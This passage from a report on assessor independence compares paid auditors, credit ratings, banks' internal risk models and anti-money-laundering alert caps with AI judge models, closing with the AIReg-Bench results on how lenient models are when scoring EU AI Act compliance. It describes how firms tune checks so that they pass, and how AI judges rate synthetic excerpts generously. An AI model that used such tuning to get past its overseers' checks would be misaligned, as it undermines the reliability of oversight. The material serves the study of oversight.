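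Insurers facing larger increases in capital requirements under new rules, proposed in 2017 and in force from the end of 2021, increased their use of private ratings more than other insurers did. Supporters say that private ratings protect confidential information, but that doesn't explain this difference. The ratings also seem to be inflated even though the investor pays for them. Having the investor pay is a weak safeguard when regulators rely on the ratings, because the investor then has the same interest in a high rating as the issuer.

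A Columbia Business School study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi found that privately rated bonds suffered more impairments (write-downs in insurers' accounts) than public ones with the same grade, yet fewer downgrades. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), of the rating agency KBRA, object that an impairment isn't a default, that the study ignores the size of each loss, and that it doesn't identify which agency rated which bond. They add that the strongest evidence concerns speculative-grade debt, about a tenth of the privately rated total. Even if the study were right, they say, life insurers would need only about $4 billion more capital, or 0.5 per cent of what they have.

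Drexler and Polacek's later paper answers part of this, because it measures defaults and finds the larger gap among investment-grade bonds. It doesn't address the point about size, and an industry-wide average could hide weak insurers. Privately rated assets make up 12 per cent of US life insurers' portfolios overall, but 36 per cent at Everlake, an insurer owned by the investment firm Blackstone.

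Since January 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have been able to contest a rating they consider unreasonable. They may compare it with other agencies' ratings of similar securities, the interest rate investors demand, and their own analysis.

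## Field experiments and inspection records on paid auditors

Researchers can measure a factory's chimney emissions a few days after an audit, but they cannot observe a bond's true risk of default. Comparing their reading with the auditor's shows how often auditors clear plants that break the rules. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made this comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat. They also worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how a randomly chosen half of the plants got their auditors. Two larger studies, of car emissions tests and of labour audits, rely on existing inspection records.

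### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

The scheme's rules included several safeguards. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm had to give up a client after three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, but hardly anyone checked the readings.

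Prices suggested that some auditors weren't taking measurements at all. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed most of them only as a formality.

### What the trial changed

The sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them received the treatment and the other 240 stayed in the ordinary system.

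| | Ordinary system | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign one at random |
| Fee | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on readings | Very few | An independent team repeats 20 per cent of them |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, the fee varies from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

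A back-check is a second, independent measurement of a sample of cases an assessor has already judged. In Gujarat, staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. Their colleges held a different class of licence, so they couldn't compete for these plants' audits. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not which plants would get one.

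In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000. The measure of accuracy was the average gap between an auditor's readings and the back-checks. Readings that were too high could offset ones that were too low, so the formula rewarded unbiased readings more than exact ones.

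Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at a sample of plants in the ordinary system. They didn't warn the auditors or give the regulator the results.

### What auditors reported and what plants emitted

The legal limit for soot and dust in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, while back-checks found 59 per cent.

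The auditors' readings bunched under the limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have bunched there if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit to suit them. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported, which makes sense if auditors were writing down a passing number instead of measuring.

Across all pollutants, 44.3 per cent of back-check readings in the ordinary system broke the limit, but only 15.5 per cent of auditors' readings did. Auditors therefore hid at least 65 per cent of the violations. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, so some may have cleaned up for the day, which would make an honest auditor look lenient. But treatment plants had the same advance notice, and the gap between their two violation rates was only 5.4 percentage points, compared with 28.8 in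 the ordinary system. The treatment cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Some remained, since treatment auditors still reported 39 per cent of soot and dust readings as just under the limit, against 14 per cent in the back-checks.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution at plants in the treatment group averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the ordinary system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

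The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was more than ten times over. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

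### Which parts of the package worked

Every treatment plant got random assignment of auditors, the higher fixed fee and the back-checks together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. The trial is therefore evidence for the whole package rather than for random assignment alone, which matters for proposals to assign assessors to AI developers.

The design largely rules out the possibility that the treatment simply attracted better auditors, because nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at treatment plants. The estimate from comparing their readings with back-checks was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

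The evidence on two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus helped, provided nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that audit firms reported more accurately at ordinary plants after a back-check on one of their clients in that group.

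They argue that higher fees, back-checks and random assignment depend on one another. An auditor could pocket a higher fee, or pass some back to the client, if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks alone would do little while plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires that supports part of this, because higher wages there reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

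The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. The reform also did nothing about the roughly 30 per cent of plants in each group that filed no audit in a given year, which probably included some of the dirtiest.

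### Car emissions tests under competition

The Gujarat trial changed the auditors' incentives but not the number of auditors competing for clients. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined competition using records of 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 licensed garages and other test stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete on price. Most also repair cars, and a driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return the next year.

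Cars were more likely to pass at stations with more competitors nearby. After controlling for the area and each car's make, model, age and mileage, each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this turned about one failure in 80 into a pass, or about 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

Stations that cluster together might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked at where the effect appeared. The pass rate didn't rise with the number of neighbours at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose, or for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. At stations in their first year, which had few regular customers, it rose about four times as fast as at established ones.

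The best clue to the method comes from how the test treats incomplete self-checks. The test reads faults from the car's own computer. A mechanic can erase a fault, but this also resets several of the computer's self-checks, which then need many miles of driving to complete. The rules let cars from 1996 to 2000 pass with two incomplete self-checks and newer cars with only one, so erasing faults to pass was easier with older cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Newer cars generally have fewer faults to hide, which may explain part of the difference.

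An incomplete self-check is a kind of missing evidence, like the "no evidence" category in *CTRAG*. A rule that allows less missing evidence gives the assessor less room to be lenient, whatever the commercial pressure.

The study by Bennett and colleagues measures only the extra leniency that comes with more competitors. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspection stations fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Bennett and colleagues concede that they can't prove competition caused the higher pass rates, because owners choose where to open stations. A later theoretical paper, *Competition and Misconduct*, finds that markets with many small firms needn't be vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising. Stations that sell the same test at the same price have little scope to specialise.

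### Labour audits in supplier factories

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked exits, only weeks after auditors had certified that it met a respected labour standard. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) looked for patterns in what such auditors report, using 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results.

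An average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| An auditor had visited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course | 0.14 more (2%) |
| Men and women on the team, instead of only men | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |

If these figures reflect cause and effect, about four extra training courses would offset the effect of letting the factory pay for its audit. The courses covered practical skills, such as spotting manipulated payrolls. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. Teams with more experience recorded more violations, but each additional year made less difference than the one before.

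The auditing company said it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, and that a factory's record usually didn't affect a brand's decision about who paid. This makes bias less likely, but Short and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences could remain. They also had no back-checks, so a lower count could mean that auditors missed violations or that the factory had fewer that day, and a higher count could include false alarms.

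The 8 per cent difference is much smaller than the 80 per cent fall in false passes in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, but one likely reason for the gap is that the factories had less control over their audits than the Gujarat plants had. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, and they could drop an auditing company whose reports they distrusted. Gujarat plants both paid their auditors and decided whether to rehire them. Who chooses the auditor may therefore matter more than who pays, although neither study tests this directly.

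### Later uses of random assignment

An Italian reform has since made it possible to test random assignment without the other parts of the Gujarat package. Until 2011, mayors chose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. The reform then introduced random assignment as each sitting auditor's term ended, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. The rest of the reform took effect immediately, so towns that switched early can be compared with those that had not yet switched.

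*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) finds that randomly assigning auditors to towns led to lasting improvements in the towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments, mainly because the towns raised more tax. The effects were larger where mayors had probably had the most influence over their auditors, which suggests that independence was the reason. They were also larger where the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off, since an assessor chosen by the assessed party may know more but be less impartial. The study measured towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits.

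India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also assign registered auditors to projects at random, Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports. In Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, lawyers argue that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the parts of an audit reform depend on one another, the results will also depend on how well the new system pays auditors and checks their readings.

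### From pollution readings to legal standards

The Gujarat trial is better evidence of cause than the ratings record because researchers randomly chose which plants changed systems, whereas S&P chose when to start charging issuers. Other differences between the two groups of plants should therefore be small. The back-checks also show how far auditors' reports were from the truth, not just from a rival's verdicts.

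But the remedy may work less well for compliance verdicts. Honest readers of the same modern slavery statement may disagree, as Bora and colleagues' annotators did, whereas honest teams measuring the same wastewater should get similar results. A single disagreement with a back-check would then be weak evidence about the assessor, and a bonus for matching the back-checker might reward guessing that person's opinions. Assessing a complex system also takes time to learn. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit such cases better, but this would give the assessor and the firm longer to grow close.

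Documents are easier to back-check than wastewater because they don't change between the first reading and the second. Back-checks can also reveal bias even when individual cases are debatable, because honest disagreements should go both ways. Suppose an assessor and a back-checker disagree on 20 of 100 advertisements. If both apply the same standard, the assessor should be more lenient in about ten of them. If the assessor is more lenient in 18, the odds of that happening by chance are about one in 5,000. An unusually strict back-checker would produce the same pattern, though, so someone independent of both would first have to settle how strictly to read the rule.

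## Banks that run the models their regulators rely on

Large banks often report their own results, whereas a plant in Gujarat could choose a lenient auditor but still had an outsider report its readings. Supervisors let banks estimate the risk of their loans and trades, then use those estimates to set each bank's capital requirement. Banks also configure the software that searches customers' payments for signs of money laundering. In both cases the firm builds or tunes a model whose results a regulator relies on, which makes banks a direct precedent for companies that tune their own compliance models.

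### From a default estimate to required capital

Capital here means money from a bank's shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks tend to regard capital as expensive, so a bank gains if it can show that its loans need less of it.

Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, a bank needed capital worth 8 per cent of an ordinary company loan, however sound the company was. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to a riskier borrower without needing more capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use either a "standard approach" much like the old rule or their own risk models, once a supervisor had approved them.

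A bank that uses its own model first estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year. A formula in the rules converts this probability into a risk weight, and the bank then calculates

required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

If the estimate is 0.38 per cent, the risk weight is 65 per cent and an unsecured loan of €100 requires about €5.20 of capital. The standard approach, with a risk weight of 100 per cent, would require €8.

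The formula is meant to cover losses in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. If borrowers' normal default probability is 0.38 per cent, about 8.3 per cent of them would default in such a year. In the simpler version of the approach, regulators assume that the bank loses 45 per cent of each defaulted loan. The formula subtracts the normal default rate because the bank should already cover ordinary losses from interest and provisions. That leaves 0.45 × (8.3 − 0.38), or about 3.6 per cent of the loan. Adjustments for the loan's length and for caution raise the requirement to 5.2 per cent.

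Required capital is most sensitive to the estimated probability of default when borrowers are safest. A bank must hold about €1.90 of capital per €100 lent if it estimates that probability at 0.06 per cent, and about €6.10 if it estimates 0.53 per cent. A bank that reports 0.06 per cent when the true figure is 0.53 per cent is therefore required to hold less than a third of the capital it should.

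### German loans with and without capital at stake

German banks moved to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models for each. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this gradual change to test whether banks estimate risk differently when the estimates affect their required capital. Banks also estimated default probabilities for borrowers in portfolios still awaiting approval, but those estimates had no effect on required capital, so the study could compare the two kinds of estimate within the same bank. The data cover loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012, made by the 45 German banks, out of 1,603, that adopted the new approach.

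Banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8 per cent for loans where their estimates determined capital requirements, but 2.6 per cent of those loans defaulted. For loans where the estimates had no effect on capital requirements, the predicted rate was 2.6 per cent and the actual rate was 2.2 per cent. The estimates that determined capital requirements were too low in all five years, through a recession and a recovery.

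The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. Estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they determined the bank's capital requirement. Correcting a typical estimate of 0.38 per cent for that gap would raise the requirement on a €100 loan from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they reported. The banks charged an average of 8.8 per cent on loans where the estimate determined capital and 7.9 per cent on the others, and the difference remained when the borrower was the same. This evidence is less direct because the researchers inferred the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts. They could do so for only a small part of the sample.

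The gap was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under approved models into four equal groups by the default probability the bank had reported.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults compared with reported | Capital per €100, from reported figures | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
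| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest errors could produce part of this pattern. Sorting loans by the reported figure puts those with estimates that were too low by chance in the top rows and those with estimates that were too high in the bottom row. But if such errors were the only cause, the riskiest group would have defaulted less often than the banks predicted, and it defaulted more often. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

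Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities of default for the same company in the same year. This comparison used only loans under approved models, so the difference can't be explained by which portfolios the banks moved to those models first.

### Why approval didn't prevent the errors

German supervisors required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk well. The bank couldn't move individual loans in or out of an approved portfolio, and it had to validate the model every year. Loan officers could override an estimate, but frequent overrides might lead the supervisor to demand a new model.

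The banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing borrowers once a model was approved, a change that a supervisor would have noticed. The errors came mostly from new loans. Among loans under approved models, defaults exceeded the estimates by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans still under the standard approach showed no such difference.

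A bank can produce this result without altering an approved model. Some inputs require judgement, such as the quality of a company's management, and staff may leave out bad news that would increase the capital requirement. Borrowers may also end up at whichever bank's model rates them most favourably, because that bank can offer the best terms. The bank will then underestimate the risk of its new customers, even if its model is right on average across all the companies it assesses. Behn and colleagues accept that this form of rating shopping may have played a part, but think the interest rates show that banks were aware of the risk.

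In either case, approval showed only that the model worked on the borrowers the bank had when the supervisor examined it. A judge model could fail in the same way if staff learned which kinds of drafts it passes and began writing more of them.

Annual checks on a single portfolio may also miss the problem. Suppose a bank reports a default probability of 0.06 per cent for 200 companies when the true figure is 0.53 per cent. If their defaults are independent, the chance that none of them defaults in a given year is about one in three, and a year without defaults gives no sign that the bank's figure is too low. Supervisors examined models one at a time and didn't see the interest rates, whereas Behn and colleagues could combine 237,985 yearly loan records from all the banks.

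Giving banks more freedom made the mismatch worse. An advanced version of the approach also lets a bank estimate how much it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at that point. Loans under this version had lower risk weights than loans under the simpler version, but higher losses.

### Banks that rate the same borrower

US evidence supports the same conclusion. When several banks share one large loan (a syndicated loan), each estimates the same borrower's risk separately. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that the banks with less capital reported lower risk. This link held when they compared each bank only with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect a permanent difference between cautious and careless banks. The link was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more or is harder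 to dispute.

Estimates by banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests the estimates contained less information. An earlier version of the work, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), put the difference in default probability across a whole portfolio at up to one percentage point.

But banks can disagree without being biased. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large US banks' risk estimates for shared loans. The estimates differed widely, but only a few banks set default probabilities systematically higher or lower than the rest, so most of the disagreement could have been noise. The two results are compatible, because a bank may report accurately for years and become optimistic only when its capital runs short.

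### Trading losses and back-testing

Supervisors can check models of trading risk much sooner than models of loan risk. A bank reports its "value at risk", typically the loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Back-testing compares that figure with the bank's actual results, and each day with a larger loss counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. Regulators place banks with up to four exceptions in a green zone, those with five to nine in yellow and those with ten or more in red (CFA Institute, 2018). Banks with more exceptions face higher capital charges and closer oversight.

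Even this quick test is often wrong. If exceptions are independent, an accurate model has an 11 per cent chance of leaving the green zone in a given year, and a model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should has a 44 per cent chance of staying in it. A bank can also improve its result by counting fees in the day's trading profit, which makes losses look smaller.

The penalty also comes late. The Basel II rules set a bank's capital by multiplying its own risk figure by at least 3, and by up to 4 if it had many exceptions. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that reports four-fifths of its true risk should have about eight exceptions a year. Eight exceptions raised the multiplier to 3.75, and 0.8 × 3.75 = 3, so the bank eventually needed as much capital as one that reported its true risk, but it needed a fifth less until the exceptions accumulated.

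A bank that is short of capital now may value that delay. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its own reported risk levels substantially more often in the next quarter. In the first draft of the paper (2014), they estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in equity tripled the number of such exceptions. Under-reporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under stress and at banks with large trading operations.

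A bank in trouble might also hold riskier positions or face more volatile markets, and either could cause exceptions even if the bank didn't intend to mislead. To test whether incentives played a role, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. The results supported the view that banks under-report to save capital. Other evidence is more mixed. Sizova found that banks that changed their trading-risk model were slightly more likely to report a switch to one that required more capital, but that these models performed worse afterwards.

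Exceptions can also reflect bad luck. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that the Federal Reserve raised the bank's multiplier after a run of exceptions. People close to the bank said that the increase was automatic and that tariff news had made markets unusually volatile. It is hard to tell from a back-test whether a bank was unlucky or understated its risk, but the test does compare the model with an outcome the bank didn't choose.

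### What internal models do well

The German banks' approved models ranked borrowers by default risk more accurately than the models still awaiting approval, but they set the overall level of risk too low. A supervisor who tests only how well a model ranks borrowers could therefore approve one that understates the risk of nearly every borrower. Bond ratings probably showed a similar mixture of leniency and better information after issuers began to pay for them.

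Abolishing the models would discard that information and restore the old incentive to lend to the riskiest company in each category. Banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks, and some of those loans may have been worth making. Behn and colleagues don't weigh such benefits against the weaker protection from losses.

They also doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would adapt to those models too. After the crisis, regulators kept the internal models but reduced how much a bank could gain from them. The 2017 Basel III reforms set minimum values for some estimates and specified in more detail how banks should make them. The European Central Bank also began a review of existing models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

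### The output floor

The most important of the Basel III changes for a bank that understates its risk is the output floor. It limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its total risk-weighted assets (its assets multiplied by their risk weights) below what the standard approach would give. The agreed limit is 72.5 per cent:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model result) and (72.5% × standard result)

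Suppose a bank has €1 billion of company loans that all carry a risk weight of 100 per cent under the standard approach. Its own model gives them an average risk weight of 49 per cent, the same as the average for loans under approved models in the German study.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Required capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard approach | €1,000 million | €80.0 million |
| The bank's model, no floor | €490 million | €39.2 million |
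| The bank's model, with the full floor | €725 million | €58.0 million |

If the bank then tuned its model to produce a risk weight of 40 per cent, it would still need €58 million. The floor therefore removes the incentive to make the model more lenient, without anyone having to prove that the model is wrong. But a bank whose model produces a risk weight of 90 per cent could still reduce its capital requirement by lowering that figure to 72.5 per cent.

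A floor also penalises some honest banks. If 40 per cent were the correct risk weight for the loans, the bank would need far more capital than their risk justified and might replace some of them with riskier loans that pay more. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a cautious estimate for one portfolio can also offset a lenient one for another.

The EU began phasing in the floor at 50 per cent in January 2025, and it is scheduled to rise to 55 per cent in 2026 and 72.5 per cent in 2030. Leaving aside the EU's temporary concessions, the bank in the example would need €44 million in 2026. US law has been stricter since 2010, because large banks must meet their capital requirements under both the standard approach and their own models. This works like a floor of 100 per cent of the US standard approach. In 2023 US regulators proposed removing banks' own credit-risk models from the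 calculation, but they began redrafting the plan after banks strongly opposed it.

### How US Bancorp fitted its alerts to its staff

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Software flags unusual payments, and investigators decide which of these alerts merit a report. The main choice, as with many judge models, is the threshold for flagging a payment. A bank with a fixed number of investigators can raise the threshold until the software produces no more alerts than they can read.

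On its software vendor's recommendation, U.S. Bank, the main subsidiary of US Bancorp, set one of its monitoring tools to produce a fixed number of alerts each month instead of flagging everything above a certain level of risk. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also had 22 rules that searched for particular warning signs, and it capped the six that produced the most alerts. US Bancorp admitted these facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Bancorp* (2018), the agreement that settled the criminal case.

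The bank acknowledged in internal notes from as early as 2005 that staffing increasingly determined the limits. Its memos typically gave a different reason, that investigators should concentrate on the 22 rules, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. In 2012 the bank had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

The bank also had good evidence that it was missing suspicious transactions. From at least 2007, it carried out below-threshold testing, in which investigators examine a sample of cases that fell just short of producing an alert. If hardly any deserve a report, the threshold is probably low enough. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) records that the bank's staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50 per cent of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a report. The rates for the four rules tested ranged from 30 to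 80 per cent. A report records only a suspicion, but the bank's own investigators thought the law required it to report these cases.

Such a test needs only a small sample. If 20 of 50 sampled cases deserve a report, the estimated rate is 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The true rate is very unlikely to be below a quarter, which is more than enough to show that the threshold is too high. The test also addresses the selective labels problem, because it establishes the correct answer for some of the cases that the software passed.

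Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle more alerts. Instead, it stopped the testing in April 2012. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the threshold.

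A new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the limit on the first tool's alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with a fixed score threshold, but staff set the threshold to reproduce the old limit, and the number of alerts stayed at about 500 a month. An outsider who saw only the threshold, which looked like a judgement about risk, could not have known how staff had chosen it.

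The bank later reanalysed six-month periods of transactions under proper settings, including transfers by non-customers that it had never monitored. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million. Only about 9 per cent of the alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the earlier tests. One likely reason is that the tests sampled cases just below the threshold, where suspicious activity should be most common. Below-threshold tests can show that a threshold is too high, but applying their rates to every case below it would greatly exaggerate the number missed.

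### Who validated the software

The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had asked for an independent validation of the software as early as 2008. The bank completed one, but the OCC objected in 2010 that the validator was too closely involved in running the system. After that, the system's manager wrote the validations himself and asked a colleague to sign them, promising that signing wouldn't mean vouching for the system. The manager expected a proper outside review to cost at least tens of thousands of dollars. US Bancorp eventually agreed to pay $528 million, plus another $70 million to the Treasury.

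In its 2008 and 2010 reviews, the OCC received documents listing monthly alert targets and the results of below-threshold tests. Bank officials didn't disclose that staffing determined the limits, even when examiners asked how the bank managed its alerts.

Guidance in force at the time covered these failures. Banks had to test their alert thresholds, document why each one suited the risk, and have someone independent validate the system. FinCEN had also warned banks that it considered it reckless to base caps on staffing. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on model risk, which called for "effective challenge" from people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed, and for comparing models' results with actual outcomes. It applied to purchased models as well as those a bank built. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models, revised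 in 2025, added expectations for machine learning, including that a model's performance should justify its complexity.

Validation of a judge model has to cover its settings as well as its software. A validator who checked only whether US Bancorp's system scored payments correctly might have approved it, because the damage came from how many of the highest-scoring payments the bank chose to review.

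### What TD Bank left unmonitored

Back-testing and below-threshold testing cannot reveal a model's failures on cases it never receives. According to the criminal charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), TD Bank's automated system monitored only about 8 per cent of the bank's transaction volume. The bank left out all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries payroll and many bills), most cheques and several other kinds of payment. Between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion in transactions went unmonitored.

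TD Bank did not substantively update its monitoring system between 2014 and 2022, despite rapid growth and repeated warnings from regulators, internal auditors and consultants. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* reports that during those years the bank introduced new services, such as the instant payment service Zelle, without ensuring appropriate monitoring. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

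Prosecutors attribute much of this to what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from year to year. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that the two executives in charge of preventing money laundering at times listed working within this limit as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. It also describes a suspected investment fraud involving more than 3,000 transactions at the bank, nearly half of them through cheques that the bank wasn't properly monitoring. TD Bank pleaded guilty to the criminal charges but neither admitted nor denied the additional facts in FinCEN's order.

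The excluded payments are like the unmonitored chat channel in the earlier example of a firm's judge, but on a much larger scale. A regulator would have found the gap only by comparing everything the bank processed with what it sent to the software.

These two cases can't show how often banks loosen their monitoring, because they come from investigations that found serious violations. Chance also affects which cases come to light. At US Bancorp, a new OCC examiner who had previously worked at the bank found evidence of the restricted alerts in 2014. The record there is unusually detailed because the bank had tested below its thresholds for years and kept the results. Prosecutors would have found much less at a bank that never ran such tests. The German loan study largely avoids this selection problem because it used a register of all large loans, not just those of banks already under suspicion.

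## Experiments on AI judges

The German banks had an incentive to make their own models lenient, but an AI judge might be lenient before the firm it assesses has tuned it. A firm that adopted such a model would get favourable verdicts without changing it. Researchers test for this leniency by comparing models' verdicts with those of human experts, or with violations that the researchers planted.

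### Leniency in untuned models

In the test closest to regulatory practice, *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether AI systems complied with the EU AI Act. Companies rarely publish their compliance files, so the team had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring tools. Each excerpt covered one of five articles of the Act, on subjects such as data governance and human oversight. The team steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and the ten models then did the same.

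The table gives the results for six of the ten models. Agreement is 1 if the model and the median expert always give the same score, and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Rank correlation measures only whether the model puts the excerpts in the right order.

| Model | Agreement with experts | Rank correlation | Average score compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.23 lower |
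| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.07 lower |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.24 higher |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | 0.46 higher |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | 0.49 higher |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | 0.74 higher |

Five of the ten models were more lenient than the experts on average, by a mean of 0.44 points, and the other five were stricter, by a mean of 0.15 points. The most lenient, o3 mini, scored 54.2 per cent of excerpts above the median expert and 1.7 per cent below. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

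GPT-4o ranked the excerpts better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it was the third most lenient. The German banks' approved models also ranked well, but their levels were too favourable. A firm could choose GPT-4o over GPT-5 and justify the choice by citing GPT-4o's slightly higher rank correlation. Asking GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" made it less lenient, but worsened its ranking, agreement with the experts and average error.

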